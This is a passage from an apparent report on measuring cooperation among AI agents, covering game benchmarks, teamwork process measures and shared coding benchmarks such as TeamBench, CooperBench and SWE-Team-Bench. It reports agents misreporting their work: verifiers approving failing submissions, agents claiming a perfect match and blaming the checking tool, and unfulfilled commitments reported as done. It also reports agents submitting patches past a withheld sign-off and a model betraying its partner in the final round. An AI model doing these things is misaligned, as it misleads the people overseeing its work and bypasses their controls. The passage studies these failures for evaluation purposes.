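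Under repetition, the player that suffered a defection can retaliate, but under reputation the partners change, so strangers must read a player's record and decide whether it deserves a response. The models did this poorly. Although they defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

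Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators worked better because they spell out how the incentives have changed, while agents have to interpret a reputation record. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions. Reputation might do better if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

The last column of the table reflects the mix of partners as much as the rules. The simulation uses the models' existing results and changes only how often they meet each other. The figure for Repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992 because models that did badly became rare, though no model changed how it played. A marketplace that tested the same rules with a different mix of agents could judge them very differently.

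A mechanism can also raise cooperation but leave the group worse off. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, allowing messages increased contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced average payoffs from 184 to 128. Payoffs fell because agents that promised to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When contributions were more productive, messages raised both contributions and payoffs. An evaluator should report what the group earned alongside how often it cooperated.

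### Crediting the agent or the rules

The difference between 0.072 and 0.801 in *CoopEval* comes mainly from the contracts, because the same models played the same games and were told to maximise their own points in both conditions. In their written reasoning, the models usually gave self-interest as a reason for cooperating under the mechanisms. This is evidence that they can recognise when cooperation benefits them, but not that they would make a sacrifice for a partner.

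Cooperation without any mechanism is better evidence about the agent itself, though it still needs the checks for understanding. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games without a mechanism, but in some cases it recognised that defecting was better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation rate alone therefore doesn't show that it was the kindest of the six models.

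Differences in score between models under the same rules also come from the agents. With a mediator available, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.868 and GPT-4o scored 0.243, partly because GPT-4o often failed to delegate when it should have. The agents also had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. An agent that can draft such a contract has a useful cooperative skill, even if it would defect without one.

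However, payoffs under a contract measure that skill poorly. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off, earned 1.138, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.557. Because contracts move points between players, a high payoff may mean an agent bargained well at its partners' expense.

To divide the credit, an evaluator can run the same task with and without the rule, and with both copies and strangers. Suppose the company charges an agent's account whenever it overspends a shared budget, and finds these invented rates of staying within the budget:

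| | With copies | With another firm's agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge in force** | 95% | 90% |
| **No charge** | 85% | 20% |

The charge adds 10 percentage points among copies and 70 among strangers. The company would have concluded that its agents hardly need the rule if it had tested only copies, and that they get along with anyone if it had tested only with the charge in force.

If the charge will always apply, the 90% is the relevant figure for joint projects, and the company may not care why its agents behave well. But it should then claim only that they behave well with the charge in place. If another firm runs the shared budget and could drop the charge, the company should plan for the 20%.

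## Measuring what the agents do together, beyond the score

Five purchasing agents can stay within a shared budget on 90% of projects without collaborating. One agent may place every order while the other four wait, or all five may work separately without needing each other. The score could be the same 90% if they shared information and divided the work, so the company might not discover the difference until a project was too big for one agent. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs *process measures*, which describe what the agents did to reach the result.

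### Making soup without teamwork

Researchers use a simplified two-player version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Neither player can make soup alone in the "forced coordination" kitchen. In the "counter circuit" kitchen, either player can, but passing onions across the counter is faster if the partner cooperates.

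*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2026) measures how much each player's actions depend on the other's. It describes every action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking one up requires it to be true. Two actions are *interdependent* when one player's action creates the condition that the other's action needs. The pair of actions is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a soup and the players aren't just handing it back and forth.

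The study tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which had learned the game by trial and error. None is a language model. In the counter circuit kitchen, two copies of COLE earned 120 points, as did two copies of HSP, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair only 1.82.

The HSP pair scored just as high by working separately, so separate work isn't a fault in itself. But the pair's 120 points don't show that HSP can cooperate. Biswas and colleagues also paired each agent with a script that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner to collect. HSP used none of the onions and the pair delivered no soup, though the script may also have got in HSP's way.

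The results were similar when people played with the agents. When cooperation was optional, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to start a handover, compared with 37% to 41% when it was required. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.19 in the optional kitchen and 0.81 in the forced coordination kitchen. The higher correlation is expected, because no soup can leave the forced coordination kitchen without a handover.

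However, a count of handovers makes a poor target. When Biswas and colleagues rewarded three of the agents for constructive interdependence during training, the count rose steadily while the reward from soup stayed about the same. They present this as a success because cooperation increased without lowering the soup reward, but it also means that agents can learn to pass more onions without doing the task any better.

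### Language models in the same kitchen

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, adapted the game for LLM agents. A chef and an assistant work in separate kitchens, exchange ingredients over a counter and talk in ordinary language. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they have to collaborate. Sun and colleagues scored how often an agent asked for the right help and how often its partner responded correctly. They also compared each agent's actions with an ideal sequence:

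efficiency = (1 + β²) × *D* / (*m* + β² × *n*)

Here *m* is the number of actions in the ideal sequence, *n* is the number the agent took, and *D* is how many of the ideal actions it performed in the right order. β sets how heavily wasted actions count. If β is 1 and an agent completes all 8 ideal actions in order but takes 12 actions, it scores 16/20, or 0.8. Under pass/fail scoring, it would get the same result as an agent that took only 8.

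The separate kitchens force agents to collaborate, so they can't show whether agents would choose to. A 2026 extension, *Beyond Task Success*, adds kitchens where either agent can finish the dish alone and collaboration only saves effort. Besides success, it examines redundant actions, how promptly partners respond, whether messages are useful, and whether results hold up with a different partner. Across three model families, teams that usually succeeded still often repeated work, answered requests late or not at all, and relied on a checking program to correct their actions. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. Prompting agents to think about what their partner knew improved some measures but did not reliably fix these problems.

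Success rates also reveal little when the task is too easy. When Yuan and colleagues tested agents in an open kitchen without messaging, every method delivered the dish almost every time, so they counted the dishes delivered in 50 steps instead. This count separates good teams from mediocre ones, but a fast cook with an idle partner can still score as well as a good team.

The measures in *Beyond Task Success* also apply to office work. For the purchasing agents, a redundant action might be a second request to the same supplier for the same quote. A prompt response would be a budget figure that arrives before the colleague has to place the order. A useful message would contain information that changes what the recipient does next. Evaluators who compare models on these measures should use the same harness for each model, because harness design can significantly affect results in Collab-Overcooked,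 according to *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*.

### Counting the actions that mattered

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, tried to measure directly how useful agents' actions are. Teams of 3 to 20 agents work in an online role-playing game, where miners might supply a smelter who supplies the smiths. Scoring works backwards from the action that completed the task. At each round, a language model judges which earlier actions made a later useful action possible. The score is the number of useful actions divided by all actions, so a run with 12 useful actions out of 27 scores 0.44.

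Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average efficiency, 0.32, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contributed to success. This exaggerates the waste, because a failed task scores zero however sensibly the agents behaved, and Gemini failed 48% of its tasks. On the tasks it completed, 61% of actions contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks (45%), but 65% of its actions on those tasks contributed. Evaluators should report the success rate and the efficiency of successful runs separately, because an average over all runs mixes them.

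Two agents could also score a perfect 1 without depending on each other, if each finished half of a job and they exchanged nothing. Comparison runs show more about what the team added. One Gemini agent with every role and item completed 28.6% of the tasks, a team without messages completed 22.9%, and a team with messages completed 52%. Messages evidently helped, but sending more of them did not lead to more success. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and succeeded in 36% of tasks, while Gemini sent 11.

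### TeamBench separates roles with file permissions

In many agent teams, the division of labour exists only in the prompts. One agent reads that it is the planner and another that it is the programmer, but nothing stops either from doing the other's job. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, used file permissions to enforce the division:

| Role | Reads the full requirements | Edits files and runs commands | Gives the final verdict |
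|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Executor | No, only a short brief | Yes | No |
| Verifier | Yes | No | Yes |

The planner must explain the requirements to the executor, and the verifier must judge the finished work from the files and the executor's test logs. A fixed program then grades the result, so the score doesn't depend on the verifier's opinion. Most of the benchmark's 851 task templates are bug reports from real software projects, and others cover data analysis, security and incident response.

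To see what the team contributes, Kim and colleagues compare it with two single agents. The *solo* agent has full access. The *restricted* agent can edit files but sees only the brief. From these they calculate the *Teamwork Necessity Index* (TNI):

TNI = (team − restricted) / max(0.05, solo − restricted)

Suppose the solo agent scores 0.80, the restricted agent 0.30 and the team 0.55. A single agent scores 0.50 lower without the full requirements. The team recovers half of that loss (0.25/0.50), so the index is 0.5. An index of 1 means the team does as well as a solo agent with full access. The floor of 0.05 prevents a tiny difference between the two single agents from producing a huge index, and Kim and colleagues exclude tasks with gaps that small when they summarise results.

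The index measures how well the team passes on and uses information that no single member can both read and act on. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a team is necessary. In the example, a company that could give one agent full access should do so, since that agent scores 0.80.

The restricted agent turns out to matter a great deal. These are pass rates for four of the models on 90 tasks:

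| Model | Solo | Restricted | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team did 20 percentage points better than the solo agent, but one Sonnet agent with less information did exactly as well as the team. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the agent with less information did better than the team. Something other than a lack of teammates held back the solo agents of all three models, so comparing only the solo agent with the team would wrongly credit teamwork with Sonnet's gain. It is unclear why the full requirements, or the longer task that came with them, should have hurt the solo agents.

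### Similar pass rates, different behaviour

Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles assigned only in prompts, on 25 tasks with three model families. Teams passed 42.7% of runs with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in the logs, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt told them not to, compared with 72 times under enforcement.

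Enforcement did not make the agents keep to their roles overall. Cases where the executor did the planning rose from 261 to 416, perhaps because it could no longer see the requirements and had to fill in the gaps. The average share of turns that broke a role was almost the same, at 6.4% with prompts and 6.2% with enforcement. Neither this overall rate nor the pass rate shows the change in the types of violation, so it is better to list violations by type.

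Information from the planner often did not make it into the executor's work. In a check of 792 runs, the planners' messages contained 79% of the crucial terms in the requirements, while the executors' commands and their output contained 24%. The second figure understates how much information got through, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its wording. Comparing the two still helps locate faults, because a term missing from the planner's message is the planner's omission, while a term the executor received but never used needs a different remedy.

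### Verifiers that approve failing work

The verifier is supposed to catch such faults, but in a separate experiment with mixed teams, verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grading program. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Verifiers rejected only 6.6% of passing work. Some approved submissions without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the job was done.

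The 49.4% rate covers only runs in which the verifier gave a verdict, and 942 of the 2,025 runs had none because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. If those runs count as failing submissions that nobody approved, the rate drops to 22.3%. The 49.4% rate indicates how far to trust the approval process when the verifier gives a verdict, while the 22.3% rate measures how often bad work gets through the whole system, breakdowns included. On a smaller set of audited tasks, the rate among runs with a verdict was 38.7%.

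These verifiers also couldn't run any tests themselves. A verifier that could might do much better, so the result applies to this arrangement and not to AI reviewers in general.

### Do teams help most on hard tasks?

Kim and colleagues divided 155 tasks into five groups by the solo agent's score, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. In the group with the lowest solo scores, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent, and in the next group 8.8 points higher. In the other three, the team scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower. Across all tasks, the team's average gain was half a point.

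They conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it already does well. They explain that planning helps on hard tasks, while a verifier's interventions can spoil work that was nearly finished. Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, which fits this explanation. But that verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, was the least discerning of the three, and a better one might have raised the score.

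Part of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Some tasks land in the bottom group because the solo agent had an unlucky run, and the next attempt at them tends to go better whether a team or a solo agent makes it. Other tasks land in the top group because of a lucky run, and the next attempt tends to go worse. An evaluator can remove this effect by running the solo agent twice, sorting the tasks by the first run, and comparing the team's results with the second. Until someone does this for TeamBench, the size of the gain on hard tasks remains uncertain.

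### People in the same roles

Eighteen people completed 40 sessions on the same platform, either alone, in teams of three or with two AI agents as partners:

| | Alone | With two AI agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions in which the person judging the work approved it | not recorded | 16 | 11 |
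| Sessions that passed every automatic check | 1 | 4 | 0 |

People with AI partners mostly approved the work and submitted it. Teams of three people put in far more effort, but their verifiers approved every submission and none passed. The strict pass counts are probably too low, because one test depended on software that the regrading couldn't fully reproduce. Even so, the teams of people satisfied 60% of the individual checks on average, well short of the complete success their verifiers certified.

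When asked what had affected the outcome most, members of these teams chose time pressure in 17 of 32 questionnaires, information missing across roles in 14, and missed verification in only 4. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the AI verifiers' record, but people who don't notice an error won't report having missed it. The sessions also covered different tasks, so the table can't show which arrangement works best, but it does show why an evaluator should check approvals from models or people against an independent result.

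### When a language model grades the teamwork

Much of what agents do together is talk. A grading program can't easily score a conversation, so many evaluators use a language model instead. *MultiAgentBench* (2025), for instance, includes a communication score that a model assigns on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues warn that such a judge may be as lenient as their verifiers.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, go further and compare what agents do, think and say in 24 games. Fixed rules score the actions. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the reasons that agents give for their moves, and a language-model judge also sorts their messages into categories such as promises, threats and reassurance. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which both knew to be the last. The scores for Kimi, out of 100, were:

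| Rounds | Cooperative behaviour | Self-interest in its reasons | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

The actions showed no warning signs before the last round, but the stated reasons had already become more selfish and the commitments vaguer. This is a good reason to read the transcript, but a judge that rewarded friendliness would have rated Kimi a good colleague almost to the end. Kimi's tone still scored 86 while its commitments were weakening, and 61 in the round when it betrayed its partner. Xie and colleagues also accept that stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

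The judge is one of the eleven models that the benchmark ranks. Xie and colleagues report that its scores agreed strongly with those of three human experts on 200 episodes, and that they found no significant favouritism, but they give no figures for either check. They also conclude that people are more consistent than models across actions, reasons and messages, but their averages for the hardest games don't clearly support this. People averaged 81, 78 and 85 on the three, a spread of 7 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's averages were within about 2 points of each other.

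Agents can sound successful even when they have not succeeded. In *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids match. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared a perfect match and blamed the tool. A judge that read only their conversation might well have believed them.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right if they have all seen the answer. Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge whether 285 TeamBench runs should pass. The models' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when the prompt included the grading program's verdict and 0.07 when it didn't, so they had mostly been agreeing with the program.

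Model judges seem to work better with narrow questions. Shu and colleagues used theirs only to label whether one action had made another possible. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 69 of 84 cases, an agreement of 0.64 after correcting for chance. Two other judge models ranked the four main teams in the same order. These results are encouraging, but the human comparison used only one annotator and a small sample.

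Judges may also favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias in 21 judges on one common test, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models preferred padded answers and Claude preferred shorter ones. Evaluators therefore have to test the particular judge they use. One way is to add polite remarks such as "great teamwork, everyone" to a finished transcript, without changing any action, and have the judge score both versions. A higher score for the polite version shows that the judge is rewarding polite wording.

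### A minimum set of process measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the team | Run the task with a solo agent, a restricted agent and the team, and give all three scores | A badly designed solo run makes any team look good |
| Dependence | Count the cases where one agent used something another had supplied and it ended up in the finished work | Separate work may be the better plan |
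| Response | Divide the requests answered correctly and in time by all reasonable requests | Agents that never ask leave nothing to measure |
| Redundancy | In successful runs, divide repeated or unused actions by all actions | A sensible double check can look like waste |
| Useful messages | Divide the messages whose contents the recipient later used by all messages | A warning may work by preventing an action |
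| Role violations | Count each kind of attempt to do another agent's job | Stepping in may rescue a failing colleague |
| False approvals | Divide the failing submissions that the verifier approved by all failing submissions, and list missing verdicts separately | A verifier that rejects everything scores perfectly, so false rejections belong beside it |

A program can calculate most of these measures from a complete log. For example, the answer rates in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* needed no judge. If a measure does need a language model, as with identifying useful messages, the model should answer yes or no about one message at a time, and a person should check a sample of its answers.

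Combining the measures into one teamwork score would hide the information each one provides, since livelier messages could offset false approvals. The purchasing company should also run the job in two versions, one that a single agent could complete and one that splits essential information among all five agents. Agents that exchange little in the first version and still do well may have chosen sensibly. They are likely to fail if they exchange just as little in the second, and the response and message figures will help the company tell whether they didn't ask, didn't answer or didn't use what they received.

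## Comparing game results with shared work

The purchasing company can use process measures to see how its agents worked together on one job, but not to learn whether the supplier's game score, cooperation in 95% of rounds, would have predicted the result. Testing that requires giving the same agents both the game and the job and comparing the scores. Economists have made this kind of comparison with people for about twenty years, and game results have usually been poor predictors.

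### Laboratory games and conduct outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, named five influences on laboratory behaviour besides money: moral concerns, being watched, the context, who chooses to take part and the size of the stakes. They wrote the value of an action *a* to a person as

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

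*W* is the effect on the person's wealth, *M* is the moral cost or benefit, *v* is the stakes, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely others are watching. A laboratory raises *s*, so if the selfish action feels wrong, people should be more generous there than when nobody is looking.

An experiment with sports-card dealers fits this prediction. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. These dealers gave hardly better cards for higher offers, unless the buyer could have the card professionally graded and might come back. In a donation study that Levitt and List also discuss, people gave 60% of their laboratory money to charities they had never given to before.

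A test can overstate how generous people are and still rank them correctly, which is often all an evaluator needs. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether games rank people correctly by generosity. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven short games, including a public goods game and an ultimatum game. After the third session, each participant left with £30 in notes and small coins and met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

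Only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and what people did outside the games was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. LSE's own summary, *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, counts 40 correlations, presumably because it omits a measure that combined the three donation requests, and reports that none was significant after correction for multiple testing. Two thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, so the games had some convergent validity but no detectable predictive validity. Finding that several games rank AI models alike therefore doesn't show that any of the games predicts how the models behave at work.

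The experiment could have missed a weak relationship. Each request reached only 44 to 73 people, and some game roles included only half of them. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant only about one time in six.

*On the external validity of social preference games* (2019) included a meta-analysis of earlier work comparing behaviour in the laboratory and the field. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in that meta-analysis was 0.14 and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that one behaviour accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The average may be too high, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

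Making a game more like the target situation can improve its predictions. Wang and Navarro-Martinez started with the dictator game and changed it step by step. They made the passive partner someone in real need, had the player earn the money first, and had the request made face to face. With each addition, the game became a much better predictor of whether the same people later gave to a charity collector in a university square, but not of their interest in volunteering. By analogy, adding invoices and suppliers to a game might improve its predictions about purchasing without improving those about software teams.

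In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) compared the effects of experimental changes rather than the ranking of individuals. When researchers had run parallel experiments in the lab and the field, the effects corresponded well, with a correlation of 0.73. Coppock and Green warn that the way researchers choose such comparisons may distort this figure. Still, a game might show fairly well whether a new rule helps, even if it poorly predicts which people will behave well.

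None of these numbers applies directly to LLM agents. Models may differ from each other more than students in one city do, and an evaluator can test each model thousands of times, so game scores might predict performance on shared work better for models than for people. Showing this would require separate evidence, starting with a shared job whose result a program can check.

### Two coding agents and one program

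*CooperBench*, from January 2026, offers 652 such jobs, built from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Two agents start with identical copies of a program, and each receives a description of one new feature to add. The features are compatible, because the researchers wrote a version of the code that contains them all and passes every test. But the agents often need to change the same lines, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict. Each task then runs as follows:

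1. Each agent works on its own machine and can take up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's files.
2. When both have finished, a program merges their changes. A small language model clears up trivial clashes, such as different styles of indentation.
3. If the changes still conflict, both agents fail.
4. Otherwise, the tests for both features run on the merged program, and the pair succeeds only if everything passes.

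In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall would be expected because more parts had to be correct. But agents that each do their part correctly 83% of the time would succeed together in 69% of tasks as a pair, 57% as a trio and 47% as a group of four, which is a smaller fall than the experiment found.

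Agents spent as much as a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But allowing messages made no significant difference to success. In one failed task, the two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

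The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent hears where its partner will add code, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it done, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
| Failed communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

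A failed merge counted against both agents, so neither could gain by letting the other down, and selfishness is an unlikely explanation for these failures. Social skill accounts for only part of the gap between solo agents and pairs, because a solo agent also sees both descriptions and can test the combined program. The partners had to rely on each other's reports, and nobody tested the merged code until it was too late to fix.

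### From 25% to 79% in eight months

The headline result was out of date by September 2026. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a team's recurring problems into rules. An agent that keeps running into a problem proposes a rule, and the software enforces it after checks and approval. For instance, it can block a change to shared code until another agent has reviewed the change against up-to-date test results. On CooperBench, two agents using Relic succeeded in 371 of 469 tasks, or 79.1%.

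Du and colleagues audited the benchmark and excluded 183 tasks, leaving the 469. Many of the faults they list look real. One setting is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the hidden tests, and another test requires an exact error message that isn't in the description. Each feature appears in several pairs, so 38 faults affected 183 tasks.

They applied the same exclusions to every system, but the exclusions didn't affect every system equally. The first column of figures covers the 616 tasks on which Relic had an official result:

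| System | Model | Before exclusions (616 tasks) | After exclusions (469 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners | GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent | GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| Leader and team member | GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 74.4% |
| Two equal partners with Relic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 79.1% |

Subtracting one column from the other shows that, on the 147 excluded tasks, the three GPT-5.5 systems each passed between 39 and 42 and Relic passed 17. The audit therefore removed tasks on which Relic did unusually badly, and without the audit Relic only ties with the leader and team member. The faults may still be real, since GPT-5.5 may have been better at guessing what the descriptions left out. But the team that built Relic also ran the audit, while the Relic runs were under way. It would be safer to have outsiders audit a benchmark before anyone sees a score.

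### The model or the software around it

The table compares different models, so it can't show how much of the progress came from Relic. A smaller comparison measures Relic's effect by using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Of 47 valid tasks, a single agent completed 26, two partners without Relic completed 13, and two partners with Relic completed 28. Relic more than doubled the number of tasks the pair completed, but the pair's lead over the single agent was only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

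Relic also changed the test conditions by having its agents merge their work into a shared version, test it and both approve it before submitting. This removes much of the isolation that made the original task hard, so the result doesn't show that the agents became better at keeping track of an unseen partner.

Du and colleagues also isolated the effect of enforcement on larger software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 teams with Relic fully met 22.2% of the groups of related requirements. The figure fell to 15.0% when the agents could still write, adopt and read their rules but the software no longer enforced them. The model was the same and the agents had rules in both conditions, so much of what looks like good teamwork came from the software enforcing those rules.

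Newer models may have helped too. On all 652 tasks, two GPT-5.5 partners succeeded in 50.5% and a single agent in 55.5%, a much smaller gap than GPT-5 had shown in January. However, the setup was labeled "coop+git", which suggests that the partners could also share code through Git, a version-control program. Ordinary pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents still did only half as well as a single agent.

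How much a team's organisation matters seems to depend on the model. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had teams build web applications from scratch under ten different arrangements, including a fixed sequence from architect to tester, a project manager who oversees everyone, and rival teams. A program scored each application out of 100. On a messaging app, the best scores ranged from 86 to 96 across the ten arrangements for GPT-5.5, from 72 to 97 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 43 to 90 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Qwen3.6-Flash scored zero under all ten. No arrangement was best for every model. Each figure appears to come from one run, so the exact ranges are uncertain.

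People designed these arrangements, as they designed Relic's system for proposing and enforcing rules. The leader-and-member team also beat a single GPT-5.5 agent on CooperBench. Agents can evidently divide work productively inside an organisation people built for them, but these results are weaker evidence that they could build one themselves.

Any such gain has to be weighed against the number of tokens used. In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, a team of eight met 16.0% of the groups of requirements, compared with 8.2% for a single agent, but used 13 times as many tokens. Relic reached 19.8% with about twice the single agent's tokens. A fair solo baseline would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

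### Finished procedures and wrong patches

In many workplaces, a job isn't done until the right people have approved it. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, November 2026) includes this requirement in a benchmark of 250 tasks based on real software faults. In each task, four or five agents each act for a different person, with private notes and limited powers. Only one agent can edit the code, a second must approve the changed files, and a third is the only one that can submit the *patch*, the finished set of changes. The benchmark scores separately whether the patch passes the project's tests and whether the team completed the required procedure.

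| Model | Patch passed | Procedure completed | Completed procedures with a passing patch | Highest possible pass rate without the header fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 27.1% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 18.8% | 40.0% |

Between 63% and 81% of completed procedures ended in a patch that didn't work. Teams that never finished the procedure produced some working patches: 16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

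The benchmark caused part of this. The agents worked on shortened copies of the code files, which began with a two-line comment that the real files lack. A patch that included lines from this comment couldn't be applied to the real program, which happened 225 times in 750 runs. The last column shows what the pass rate would be if all those patches were otherwise correct, which is surely too generous an assumption. Even so, the possible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide enough to make the ranking of the three models uncertain.

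An earlier set of runs gives a firmer lower limit. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the procedure in all 50 of the simplest tasks, and 27 of its patches passed. Of the 23 failures, 10 contained the comment, so at least 13 of the 50 teams delivered a bad patch for some other reason.

The agents had no way to learn that a patch would fail the project's full tests, because the tool that recorded test runs never ran them, so it would be harsh to call these teams careless. The verifiers in TeamBench had a similar handicap. Because Wang and colleagues tested only teams, their results don't show how often one agent with all the notes and powers would have fixed the same faults.

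A software fault in the same experiment revealed a difference in how teams behave. In 150 of the tasks, an additional agent responsible for quality, security or releases had to sign off, but the fault left it without some of its records. With Claude Opus 5.5, this agent withheld approval in 120 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it withheld approval in 52 runs, and in 49 of those a colleague submitted the patch anyway. Both outcomes count as an unfinished procedure. A company whose agents approve payments would probably prefer the team that waited, though it would want the agent to call a person instead of waiting.

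### What shared work leaves out

Like games, work tasks cover only a small part of what people mean by collaboration. All three benchmarks above concern software, largely because tests make software easy to grade. Of the 250 tasks in SWE-Team-Bench, 164 come from one project, the web framework Django.

The tests of shared work contain almost no conflict of interest. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as cooperative, and in CooperBench the partners succeed or fail together. A prisoner's dilemma measures how an agent behaves when it can gain at a partner's expense, so there is little reason to expect it to predict results where no such gain is possible. Even if game scores and shared-work scores turned out to be unrelated, the game might still be useful for studying negotiations. The Concordia contest included conflicting interests, but its strikes and price talks were simulated too.

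A purchasing task could include private information and an incentive to mislead without becoming a game. Suppose five agents each buy for a different department and receive a private list of what that department needs. The agents share one budget, and an agent can get more of it by exaggerating its department's needs. Because the evaluator wrote the lists, a program can count every exaggeration and every real need that went unmet.

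### How to test whether a game forecasts shared work

Published scores are a poor basis for comparing game results with shared work. *CoopEval* tested six models in games and *CooperBench* tested five in coding, so even if all five had been in both studies, a correlation between the scores would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. A better study would need many more models, and researchers would have to settle several things before the first run.

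An evaluator first needs to state which game should forecast which behaviour. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that only 34 named any setting outside the laboratory to which their games should apply, such as bargaining between couples, tipping or taxation. Without a stated target, a researcher can explain away a failed forecast by saying that the game was never meant for that setting, and can justify a successful one with an analogy made up afterwards. For CooperBench, an evaluator might predict that a promise-keeping game will forecast broken commitments better than it forecasts unanswered questions. If it forecasts both equally well, it is probably measuring something more general.

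General capability is the likeliest candidate, since a strong model may do well at both games and coding without being any better at working with others. Let *r*<sub>gw</sub> be the correlation between game and work scores, and *r*<sub>gc</sub> and *r*<sub>wc</sub> their correlations with capability. The correlation that remains once capability is held constant is

(*r*<sub>gw</sub> − *r*<sub>gc</sub> × *r*<sub>wc</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>gc</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − *r*<sub>wc</sub><sup>2</sup>)).

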